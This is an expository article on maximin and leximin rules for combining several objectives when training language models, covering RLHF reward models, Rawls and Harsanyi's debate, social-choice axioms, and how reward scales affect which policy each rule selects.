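# Maximin and leximin rules for combining several training objectives

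## What do maximin and leximin mean for a model trained on several objectives?

Maximin and leximin are rules for choosing between options when each option has several scores. Maximin selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Both rules come from work on fairness between people, where each score stands for one person's welfare. Maximin is also called egalitarian or Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls). In AI training, the options are different versions of a model, and each score measures how well a version does on one of its developers' objectives.

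### Training on human comparisons

The simplest case has only one score. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. It can then continue text well but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic remedy, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then have people compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

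Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example of such a comparison. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer proposes a polite apology and a new deadline, the other tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. People prefer the first. To turn many such verdicts into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If r(q, y) is the score of answer y to prompt q, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

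P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(q, y) − r(q, y′)])).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that about 73% of people prefer the first answer. Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same percentage, because only the difference between the scores matters. This is one reason scores from two separate reward models need not share a scale.

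The language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y|q) over answers to each prompt, is the policy. The last step looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(q, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this step, by averaging log(π(y|q) / π_ref(y|q)) over the policy's answers. Developers include it because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases the proxy too hard ends up with answers that score well and are not good. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(q, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two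 answers that start out equally likely, with scores one point apart. At β = 1 the better answer ends up with 73% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 with more than 99.99%.

Developers now use rewards from several sources, including human comparisons and programs that check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The source makes little difference here, because every reward assigns a number to an answer.

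### Where several objectives come from

Developers often want several qualities from the same answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, trained models to write code with separate rewards for working code, staying within a length limit and avoiding bugs. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a language model whose training combined checkable rewards and a learned reward model with a separate reward for length. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention a system that trades off 19 qualities, including honesty, verbosity and safety.

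The objectives can also come from different groups of people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns an average in which each group counts according to its share of the data. Suppose 80% of raters come from a group that prefers answer y nine times in ten, and the other 20% from a group that prefers it one time in ten. The reward model learns that people prefer y 74% of the time, which describes neither group. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a case of this kind with film reviews, in which the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity. A model trained on the single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity completely. They had set the two groups up to differ this sharply, so the experiment shows that averaging can override a minority's preference, but not how often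 this happens. The alternative is to give each group its own reward and treat that group's average satisfaction as an objective.

A third source of objectives is the range of tasks one model has to handle. Lambert describes recent training recipes in which developers train a specialist model for each domain and then train one final model on the specialists' feedback. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each had more than ten. Performance in each domain is then an objective for the final model, which can do badly in one domain and still have a good average.

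### The rules in symbols

Let x be a solution, which in training means a policy, and let f_i(x) be its value on objective i. For a reward r_i, this value is the average of r_i over prompts and over the policy's answers. With n objectives, each solution has an objective vector

f(x) = (f_1(x), f_2(x), …, f_n(x)).

A model trained on several objectives has a vector of scores, one for each objective, and vectors have no natural ordering as single numbers do. Some solutions can still be ranked. Solution y dominates solution x if y is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto optimal if no available solution dominates it. Usually many solutions are Pareto optimal, each with a different trade-off, so developers need another rule to choose among them.

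The usual rule is a weighted sum. Developers fix weights w_1 to w_n, none of them negative, and maximise

w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + … + w_n f_n(x).

With equal weights, a weighted sum of rewards is the utilitarian rule, or plain sum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) presents the weighted sum as the standard first step when training uses several rewards. It is easy to use because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so developers can give each answer the single score w_1 r_1 + … + w_n r_n and train as if there were only one reward.

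Maximin replaces the sum with the smallest value:

maximise over x: min{f_1(x), …, f_n(x)}.

Here the shortcut fails. Suppose a policy gives two kinds of answer equally often, one with rewards (10, 0) and the other with rewards (0, 10). Scoring each answer by its lower reward gives 0 every time. Yet the policy averages 5 on both objectives, so its maximin value is 5. The minimum has to apply to the averages, and an algorithm that looks at one answer at a time doesn't see those. (The KL penalty causes no extra trouble. It takes the same amount off every objective, so it leaves the lowest one lowest.)

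For leximin, sort the objective values from smallest to largest and write σ_k(x) for the k-th smallest. The sorted vector is then (σ_1(x), σ_2(x), …, σ_n(x)), and maximin looks only at σ_1. Leximin prefers y to x if, at some position k,

σ_j(y) = σ_j(x) for every j < k, and σ_k(y) > σ_k(x).

Leximin sorts each solution's objective values from lowest to highest, then compares two solutions at the first position where their values differ. The solution with the larger value there ranks higher. A solution is leximin-optimal if no other available solution ranks above it. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) lists max-min fairness, lexicographic min-max and leximax as other names for the same rule.

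### Three options

Take three options with three objectives each.

| Option | Objective values | Sum | Sorted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 5, 5) | 13 | (3, 5, 5) |
| b | (3, 3, 9) | 15 | (3, 3, 9) |
| c | (2, 9, 9) | 20 | (2, 9, 9) |

All three are Pareto optimal. The plain sum selects c. Maximin rules out c, whose lowest value is 2, and leaves a and b tied at 3. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing their second-smallest values, 5 for a and 3 for b, and selects a.

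Choosing a over c gives up seven points of total score to gain one point on the lowest objective. Whether that is a good trade depends on the moral case for putting the worst-off first, and on whether a point on one objective is worth a point on another. A weighted sum can also select a, but only if objective 1 carries more than four fifths of the total weight and objective 2 carries more than twice as much as objective 3. To choose such weights, developers would need to know beforehand which objective would end up lowest.

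Maximin can also rank an option equal to one that dominates it. For example, option a dominates a fourth option, (3, 4, 5), but maximin ranks the two as equal because both have a lowest value of 3. Leximin always ranks the dominating option higher, because raising one objective without lowering any other raises at least one sorted value and lowers none. A leximin-optimal solution is therefore always Pareto optimal, as *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) also notes.

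Developers need not settle on a single option. They could draw one at random, with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c, and judge the mixture by its average value on each objective. On objective 1 the mixture scores

3p_a + 3p_b + 2p_c = 3 − p_c.

Any chance of c therefore pulls the lowest value below 3, so p_c must be zero. That leaves mixtures of a and b, with values (3, 5 − 2p_b, 5 + 4p_b). The second-smallest value, 5 − 2p_b, is largest when p_b = 0, so leximin again selects a, now with certainty. Maximin is even less decisive than before, since every mixture of a and b has a lowest value of 3.

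In other cases mixing does help. If the only options are (4, 0) and (0, 4), each has a lowest value of 0, but a coin toss between them averages (2, 2). Mixing never raises the highest plain sum, because an average of totals can't exceed the largest of them. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) states this as a lemma. A procedure built to maximise sums will therefore return one option and leave any mixing to its caller.

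Mixing also removes ties. The options (3, 5, 5) and (5, 3, 5) have the same sorted values, so leximin ranks them equally, but an even mixture gives (4, 4, 5), which beats both. Abernethy and colleagues prove more generally that if the available objective vectors form a closed and bounded convex set, exactly one of them is leximin-optimal. The mixtures of any finite list of options form such a set.

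With a mixture of policies, a language model system draws one of several trained policies at random and answers with it. The guarantee applies to averages, but a user in any one conversation gets whichever policy was drawn.

### Leximin and fixed priorities

The word "lexicographic" is also used for a fixed-priority rule, which is easy to confuse with leximin. A fixed-priority rule ranks the objectives in advance, maximises the first, and uses each later objective only to break remaining ties. Abernethy and colleagues distinguish their own rule, which sorts the values before comparing them, from work that fixes the order of the objectives beforehand.

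In the example above, the ranking 1, 2, 3 selects a, because objective 1 leaves a and b tied and a is better on objective 2. The ranking 1, 3, 2 selects b, and every ranking that starts with objective 2 selects c. Of the six possible rankings, one selects a, two select b and three select c. Leximin selects a whatever the ranking, because its result does not depend on which objective is which.

Liu and colleagues describe a practical version of fixed priority. The easier reward is set to zero unless the more important reward has reached a threshold t. For example, a model trained this way would get no reward for brevity until its answers were correct enough.

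Leximin differs from a fixed priority for harmlessness in a way that matters for safety. Suppose a model scores 4 on helpfulness and 6 on harmlessness, and the two scales are comparable. Leximin favors a change to 5 and 5 because the lowest score rises, while a fixed priority for harmlessness rules it out because harmlessness falls. Leximin therefore doesn't suit developers who want harmlessness never to give way to helpfulness.

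### An ordinary training run as a solver

A solver, or oracle, is a procedure that takes a problem with one objective and returns a solution. Whoever uses it treats it as a black box and relies only on how good the result is. An exact solver returns the best solution x*. An (α, ε)-approximate solver returns some x with

f(x) ≥ α · f(x*) − ε,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and ε is zero or more. If the best possible value is 10, a solver with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.5 guarantees at least 8.5.

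Sums are often much easier to maximise than minimums. The 2024 paper by Hartman and colleagues gives the example of dividing indivisible goods among people who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Giving each item to whoever values it most maximises the total value, but maximising the smallest value anyone receives is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast on every large case. Their solver therefore handles only weighted sums. It takes n non-negative weights and returns an option whose weighted sum is at least α times the best available.

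In an ordinary training run, developers roughly do two things: they supply weights for the objectives, and they train a policy on the combined reward. Reinforcement learning on language models needs a large investment in infrastructure, as Lambert points out. The standard algorithms also take one number per answer as the reward. If developers can apply maximin or leximin through repeated runs of this kind, they can keep the same infrastructure and algorithms and change only the rewards.

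A training run is best treated as an approximate solver whose α and ε nobody has measured. Zeng and colleagues note that the average reward and the KL penalty both range over too many prompts and answers to compute, so training works from samples. The algorithm can also add distortions. The widely used GRPO algorithm generates several answers to the same prompt and rescales their scores by the group's mean and standard deviation. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. When the first answer passes neither test and the second passes one, the rescaled scores are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second answer passes both tests instead, the rescaled scores are the same, so the extra success does not raise its score. They also found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights.

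## Why favour the objective or group that fares worst?

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from political philosophy, where the options are ways of organising a society and the scores are people's prospects in life. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own class, talents or tastes. One of his answers is the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. In his example, the gap in prospects between entrepreneurs and unskilled workers is just only if narrowing it would leave the workers even worse off, for instance because the entrepreneurs' better prospects speed up innovation that eventually benefits everyone.

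Rawls bases the scores on an index of primary goods, such as income and opportunity, rather than on happiness. He compares typical members of social positions, not individuals. He also puts basic liberties first and does not let a society trade them for income. His full theory therefore combines a fixed-priority ordering with maximin.

Rawls discusses leximin only briefly. He usually assumes that any change in one group's prospects also changes those of the worst-off. When that assumption fails, a change could help others without affecting the worst-off, and the difference principle would not favour it. For such cases he states a "lexical difference principle", which is leximin, and cites a footnote in the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He uses the simpler form for the rest of the book.

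### Choosing without knowing the odds

Rawls compares the choice behind the veil of ignorance to a gamble with unknown odds, and illustrates it with a table of gains and losses in dollars.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −700 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 2 | −800 | 700 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 500 | 600 | 800 |

Maximin selects decision 3, whose worst result is a gain of $500. If the three circumstances are equally likely, decision 3 also has the highest average, $633 against $433 for each of the others, so the table does not really test the rule. Maximin and the highest average select different decisions if, say, circumstance 3 has an 80% chance and the others 10% each. Decision 2 then averages $1,110 and decision 3 only $750, but maximin still selects decision 3.

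Rawls accepts that maximin is a poor general rule for gambles. He thinks it makes sense when the chooser cannot reliably estimate the odds, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could get an intolerable outcome from the other options. He argues that the choice behind the veil has all three features. For example, someone who agreed to maximise average welfare might end up in a society that restricts their liberty for the benefit of everyone else.

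Readers took this to mean that the difference principle depends on maximin as a rule for gambling. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) rejects that reading. He calls the fairness criterion and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and sets out to defend the first without the second. The distinction is also useful for training, because a developer could favour the lowest objective either out of fairness to someone or as insurance against a bad outcome, and only the fairness reason requires someone to be fair to.

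### From two-person conflicts to leximin

Economists instead asked which rules satisfy a short list of conditions. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) imagine a planner who has to rank several options and knows how well off each person would be under each one. Their conditions include the following.

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who gets which value, so (3, 5) and (5, 3) rank equally.
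- Pareto: an option that is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, ranks higher.
- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on people's values under those two options.
- Separability: people who are equally well off under every option do not affect the ranking.
- Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond: if two options differ for only two people, and the same one of them is worse off either way, the option that is better for that person ranks higher.

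Hammond equity ranks x above y whenever y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j and everyone else has the same value in x and y.

The plain sum meets every condition except Hammond equity. Maximin fails the Pareto condition, as the earlier tie between (3, 5, 5) and (3, 4, 5) showed, and it also fails separability. It ranks (5, 6, s) above (4, 9, s) when s is 7 but ranks them equally when s is 3, although the third person gets s either way and nothing has changed for the two people the choice affects. Leximin ranks (5, 6, s) higher in both cases. In training, a single objective that no available policy can raise is enough to stop maximin from ranking policies by the other objectives.

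Hammond equity looks only at who is worse off. The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter, and this is what pushes a rule towards leximin. Recall option c from the earlier example, with values (2, 9, 9), and option a, with values (3, 5, 5). If the three values belong to three people, the conditions rank a above c in three steps:

1. (2.4, 5, 9) ranks above (2, 9, 9) by Hammond equity. The worst-off person gains 0.4 and the second person loses 4.
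2. (2.7, 5, 5) ranks above (2.4, 5, 9) by Hammond equity again. The worst-off person gains 0.3 and the third person loses 4.
3. (3, 5, 5) ranks above (2.7, 5, 5) by the Pareto condition.

The argument would still work if the gains in the first two steps were 0.0001. With 1,000 people, 999 such steps would lower everyone else almost to the level of the worst-off person, who would gain next to nothing. A condition about conflicts between two people therefore also determines how to resolve conflicts between one person and everyone else.

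d'Aspremont and Gevers show that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, Pareto, independence and their version of Hammond equity. They credit the argument to a paper that Hammond published in 1976 and note that his own equity condition is slightly weaker than theirs. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, later showed that the same step from two people to a whole society works for other ideas of equity as well, provided that people's welfare can take any pattern and the independence condition holds.

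Someone who dislikes leximin will reject the theorem's assumption of Hammond equity, which already gives one of two people absolute priority over the other. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves call the condition extremist. But they have a second result that does not assume it. If the planner can compare people's levels of welfare but not the sizes of their gains, the remaining conditions, with separability included, leave only leximin and its mirror image, a rule that favours the best-off. If the planner can compare gains but not levels, anonymity, Pareto and independence lead to the plain sum. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on which comparisons between scores make sense, which is a separate question for reward models.

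### Networks, lotteries and games

Engineers and game theorists adopted the same rule for their own purposes. Abernethy and colleagues list bandwidth sharing in computer networks among its first applications. Suppose connections A and B share a link with a capacity of 2, and connections B and C share a link with a capacity of 10. Maximising the sum gives A 2, C 10 and B nothing, for a total of 12. Leximin gives A and B 1 each and C 9, which lowers the total to 11 but leaves no connection without bandwidth.

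A more recent case is citizens' assemblies, where organisers must draw a panel from volunteers so that it matches the population in age, sex and so on. This can leave some volunteers with a much smaller chance of a seat than others. A leximin lottery raises the smallest of these chances first. Maximising their sum would not help, because the chances always add up to the number of seats, even if the organisers pick the same people every time. Hartman and colleagues also mention leximin lotteries for unused classrooms and for events with limited capacity, where each group of friends wants to attend only if all of them get in.

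Leximin's uses in game theory are older. In 1961 Melvin Dresher used it to choose between strategies in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one strategy wins 0 against the opponent's first move and 1 against the second, while another wins 0 and 5. Both guarantee 0, so maximin doesn't choose between them. Leximin selects the other strategy because it wins more if the opponent mistakenly plays the second move. David Schmeidler's nucleolus, from 1969, divides a joint profit among players who could also form smaller coalitions. Each coalition's complaint is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

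In Dresher's game, the player guards against the worst of the moves that an opponent might make. The entries are these moves rather than people with claims to fair treatment. So leximin has been used to guard against the worst case for about as long as it has been used as a rule of justice.

### Harsanyi's objection

The plain sum and maximin often agree. Sen (1974) compares them for a cake divided among people who each gain less from every further slice. If everyone benefits from cake in the same way, both rules divide it equally. They disagree when some people benefit more than others. Suppose person A gets welfare √a from a slices, person B gets only ½√b from b slices, and there are 100 slices. The sum is largest when A gets 80 and B gets 20, because B benefits less from cake. For the same reason, maximin gives B 80 and A 20, which leaves both with a welfare of about 4.5.

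The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin gave absurd results in such cases. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) first argues against maximin as a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. In its example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, maximin selects the tedious job, however small the risk and however good the alternative.

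Harsanyi then gives an example about fairness. A doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. That conclusion depends on how one measures welfare. If welfare means remaining life, whoever goes without the drug dies at once and is the worst-off, so the two options tie on the lowest value. Leximin then compares decades of life with a few months, which favours the healthier patient.

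His educational cases are harder to answer. In one of them, society can pay for a very expensive treatment that slightly helps a person with a severe mental disability, but only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. The difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

To illustrate the objection, suppose one person has a welfare of 1 and nine others have 10 each. Two policies would help the worst-off person but make the others worse off. The last column gives Nash welfare, the product of all ten values.

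| Option | Worst-off person | Each of the other nine | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 10 | 91 | 1,000 million |
| Tiny gain | 1.1 | 5 | 46.1 | 2.1 million |
| Large gain | 4 | 9 | 85 | 1,550 million |

Maximin and leximin favour both policies over no change, including the one that halves the welfare of nine people to give the tenth an extra 0.1. The sum favours neither. Nash welfare favours only the policy with the large gain, because a product responds to proportional changes. Multiplying one value by 4 outweighs cutting nine others by a tenth, but multiplying it by 1.1 falls far short of making up for halving them. For a gain from 1 to 1.1, Nash welfare would allow a loss of up to about 0.1 to each of the others, the sum up to about 0.01 each, and leximin any loss that keeps them above 1.

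A rule can give extra weight to the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. Nash welfare does this by multiplying everyone's values together, but it needs all of them to be positive, and a single zero makes the product zero.

Harsanyi preferred the average. In his version of the veil, the chooser has an equal chance of becoming each member of society and maximises expected welfare, which is equivalent to maximising average welfare. He argues that anyone who follows maximin behaves as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person. In the example, the chance of being that person is 10%. A chooser who maximised expected welfare would prefer the tiny gain only if that chance were above 98%, and the large gain only if it were above 25%.

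Rawls anticipated a version of the objection. He admits it seems odd that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that real societies don't face such choices, because with equal liberties and open careers, the prospects of the better-off can rise only in ways that also raise those of the worst-off, at least up to a point. This claim about the available options may be right for societies, but a developer can't assume it holds for a model, where nothing guarantees that improving one objective will improve the others. The developer can, however, train a few policies and measure how much the other objectives fall when the lowest one improves.

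Rawls later answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that his cases have nothing to do with scale. A health service also has to choose between giving scarce staff to the patients who would benefit most and giving them to the most hopelessly ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. His reply seems right on this point, since if absolute priority is wrong for two patients, we need a further argument for why it would be right for a country.

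Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals more than decision theory. In his reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's welfare is added up. If so, calculation can't settle the dispute, and a developer who chooses between the sum and maximin for groups of users is taking a moral position. Harsanyi himself thought maximin could serve as an approximation in work on taxes and income distribution, because it needs less detailed comparisons of different people's welfare.

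### Do objectives have claims?

These arguments apply fairly directly when each objective measures the satisfaction of a different group of users. The minority in the earlier film-review experiment could make much the same complaint as a neglected group in a society, and putting the worst-off group first is one way to answer it.

Maximin over groups protects only each group's average, though. Suppose there are two groups of two users. The first policy gives one group satisfaction scores of 1 and 9 and the other 5 and 5, so both groups average 5. The second policy gives them 4 and 4 and 6 and 6, for averages of 4 and 6. Maximin selects the first policy, even though it leaves one user at 1 and the second policy leaves nobody below 4. The choice of groups therefore matters as much as the choice of rule. Anonymity also gives a group of ten people the same standing as a group of ten million, which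 only some developers will want.

If some users want short answers, the claim belongs to them and not to brevity itself, which nobody wrongs by neglecting. The objective that captures their claim is their satisfaction, not a score for length. Similarly, when a model does badly in one language, the speakers of that language have the complaint.

The formal argument for leximin also fails when the objectives are qualities such as harmlessness and brevity. Anonymity implies that a model scoring 9 for harmlessness and 3 for brevity is exactly as good as one scoring 3 for harmlessness and 9 for brevity, and hardly any developer would agree. Hammond equity would justify a large loss of accuracy for a tiny gain in brevity whenever brevity scored lower than accuracy both before and after the change. Separability is doubtful too, because the value of a short answer depends on whether the answer is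 right.

Insurance is a better reason. Suppose the true value of a policy is a weighted sum of its objectives, but developers don't know the weights. For any non-negative weights that add up to 1, the weighted sum is at least as large as the lowest objective value, and it equals that value if all the weight falls on the lowest objective. In symbols,

min over w of [w_1 f_1(x) + … + w_n f_n(x)] = min{f_1(x), …, f_n(x)}.

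A policy that maximises the smallest value has the best guarantee against a wrong choice of weights. The unknown weights correspond to the unknown circumstances in Rawls's table, so his conditions apply here too. The guarantee is worth having if developers really have no idea of the weights, gain little from scores above the minimum, and could not accept a very low score on any objective.

Developers often know more than that. If one policy scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, and another scores 4 for each, maximin selects the second. But if developers are sure that brevity deserves no more than a fifth of the weight, the first policy is worth at least 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, and the second is worth 4. Maximin then guards against a weighting that the developers have ruled out. This is Harsanyi's complaint about the job in Chicago.

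Another possible reason is that some qualities cannot make up for one another. Code is useless if it runs fast but gives wrong results, or if it is correct but never finishes, so the value of such an answer is close to its lowest score. This supports taking the minimum score within each answer, which developers can write into a single reward without any maximin rule across objectives. Maximin applies to averages, as explained earlier, so a policy that alternates between these two kinds of useless code can still do respectably on both objectives.

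Rawls's treatment of basic liberties is a closer model than his difference principle for a quality that should never be traded away. For example, developers would first require a set level of harmlessness, then apply maximin or leximin to the qualities they are willing to trade.

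## What must be settled before reward scores can be compared?

Maximin ranks policies by their lowest-scoring objective. If a policy scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, helpfulness counts as the lowest, but this comparison makes sense only if the two scores share a zero and a unit. Reward models trained on human comparisons don't guarantee a shared zero or a shared unit.

### An arbitrary zero

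Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so adding an amount C(q) to the score of every answer to prompt q changes none of the predicted preferences, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the original and shifted scores fit the comparisons equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

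With a single reward, this does no harm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two rewards that differ by such a shift have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, the shift multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, exp(C(q)/β), and the rescaling cancels that factor.

A shift in a reward model's scores changes that objective's average by the same amount for every policy, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. For example, if developers retrain their harmlessness reward model on the same data and the new scores are 3 points lower throughout, every policy's average harmlessness score falls by 3 points. The shift matters once a minimum combines this reward with another, because it can change which of the two is lower.

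| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, old scores | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Policy 2, old scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Policy 1, new scores | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Policy 2, new scores | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Maximin selects policy 2 with the old scores and policy 1 with the new ones, although nobody's preferences have changed. The sum selects policy 1 both times. A weighted sum also selects the same policy both times, whatever the weights, because the shift lowers both policies' totals equally.

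Adding a large enough constant to one objective's scores determines which objective comes first. If harmlessness scores were 100 points higher, helpfulness would always score lowest, and leximin would use harmlessness only to break ties. If they were 100 points lower, harmlessness would come first. In either case, leximin would become a fixed-priority ordering whose order depends on an arbitrary constant.

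The unit is less arbitrary, because a one-point lead always implies the same split of choices. But the size of a lead reflects both how much people care and how consistently they choose. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) multiply the difference between the two scores in the model by an extra factor, η. When η is large, annotators almost always choose the answer they value more. Comparisons reveal only the product of η and the difference, so if two groups value answers identically but one rates carelessly, the careless group's reward model will show smaller differences.

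Some rewards have a natural zero, such as the share of programs that pass their tests. Even then, passing the tests 70% of the time and meeting a length limit 70% of the time may not be equally valuable.

### What each rule tolerates

D'Aspremont and Gevers's results link leximin to comparisons of levels and the plain sum to comparisons of gains. Separately trained Bradley-Terry rewards allow comparisons of gains at best. The table shows which changes to the objective values can alter each rule's choice.

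| Change to the objective values | Weighted sum | Maximin and leximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate shift for each objective | Same choice | Can change | Can change |
| A separate positive multiplier for each objective | Can change | Can change | Same choice |
| One increasing transformation for all objectives | Can change | Same choice | Can change |

A multiplier on one objective has the same effect on a weighted sum as a change of weight. Nash welfare avoids this problem, an advantage that Vamplew and colleagues also mention, but it depends on the zero. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, add the same constant to every group's reward to keep all values positive, and warn that a different constant may lead to a different policy. For example, Nash welfare ranks (3, 4) above (1, 7), because 12 is more than 7. Add 10 to every value and the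 products are 182 and 187, so the order reverses. The minimum still favours the first option, since both groups received the same shift. (A guarantee of, say, 90% of the best possible value also needs a true zero, which matters again for errors in learned rewards.)

Leximin depends only on the order of the scores, so applying the same increasing transformation to every score leaves its choice unchanged. For example, squaring turns (5, 5) and (1, 8) into (25, 25) and (1, 64). The option with the higher sum changes from the first to the second, but leximin favours the first both times.

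This tolerance applies to fixed outcomes. In training, an objective's value is an average over answers, and averaging transformed scores generally gives a different result from transforming the average score. Suppose a steady policy scores 4 on both objectives with every answer, while an erratic policy scores 9 on both objectives for half its answers and 0 on both for the rest. The erratic policy averages 4.5 on each objective, so maximin selects it. If every score is replaced by its square root, the steady policy averages 2 and the erratic policy averages 1.5, so maximin selects the steady policy.

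Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them are the only changes that are always safe for leximin on averages. With a KL penalty, the multiplication has a side effect, because doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving β. Leximin therefore needs a common unit and a common zero, whereas the sum needs only a common unit. Comparing averages requires more than learning each reward up to an increasing transformation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that learning this much is enough, since the aim is to identify good answers, and that is true when one reward is used to pick the best of several answers.

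### Baselines, standard deviations and ranges

A simple remedy is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The shift C(q) cancels, and a score of zero now means that an answer is as good as the reference. Wang and colleagues use a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as their reference for harmlessness. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that objective they sample 64 answers to each prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and use the 85th percentile of their scores. They then transform the centred scores in a way that partly imitates a minimum. Using these zeros for maximin would assume that a refusal is as satisfactory for harmlessness as an 85th-percentile answer is for helpfulness. Switching to the 95th percentile would lower all the helpfulness scores, so maximin would put more emphasis on helpfulness.

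Developers could also subtract the average score of the reference model π_ref. Maximin then maximises the smallest improvement over that model, which isn't the same as helping the worst-off. Say the reference model satisfies 80% of one group and 40% of another, and training adds 5 points for the first group and 10 for the second. The first group now counts as the lowest because it improved less, even though 85% of its members are satisfied, compared with 50% of the second group.

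Subtraction leaves the units of the scores unchanged. Standardisation subtracts the mean and also divides by the standard deviation, which assumes that one standard deviation of helpfulness counts as much as one of harmlessness. That is doubtful if the answers hardly differ in harmlessness, because dividing by a small standard deviation makes trivial differences look large. The mean and standard deviation should also come from a fixed set of answers, or the zero and the unit of the scale will change during training.

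Recent methods for training on several rewards recompute them at every step. Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately within a prompt's group of answers before adding them up. Answer y_j gets the training signal

Σ_i w_i · (r_i(q, y_j) − m_i(q)) / s_i(q),

where m_i(q) and s_i(q) are the mean and standard deviation of reward i within the group. A further normalisation over the whole batch stops the signal from growing with the number of rewards. In the earlier two-answer example, where GRPO gave the same signal for one passed test as for two, GDPO gives the better answer 0.7071 for one and 1.4142 for both.

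Standardising each reward separately keeps one from dominating training simply because of its scale. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training with two rewards, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers combined the rewards before normalising them, the second dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell.

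Results for GDPO are mixed. Liu and colleagues report up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on AIME, a mathematics competition. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but less accurate with a 3-billion-parameter model (35.6% against 36.3%). *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports average helpfulness scores of 5.17 for GDPO and 5.11 for GRPO, and average safety scores of 6.44 for GDPO and 6.41 for GRPO. The safety difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

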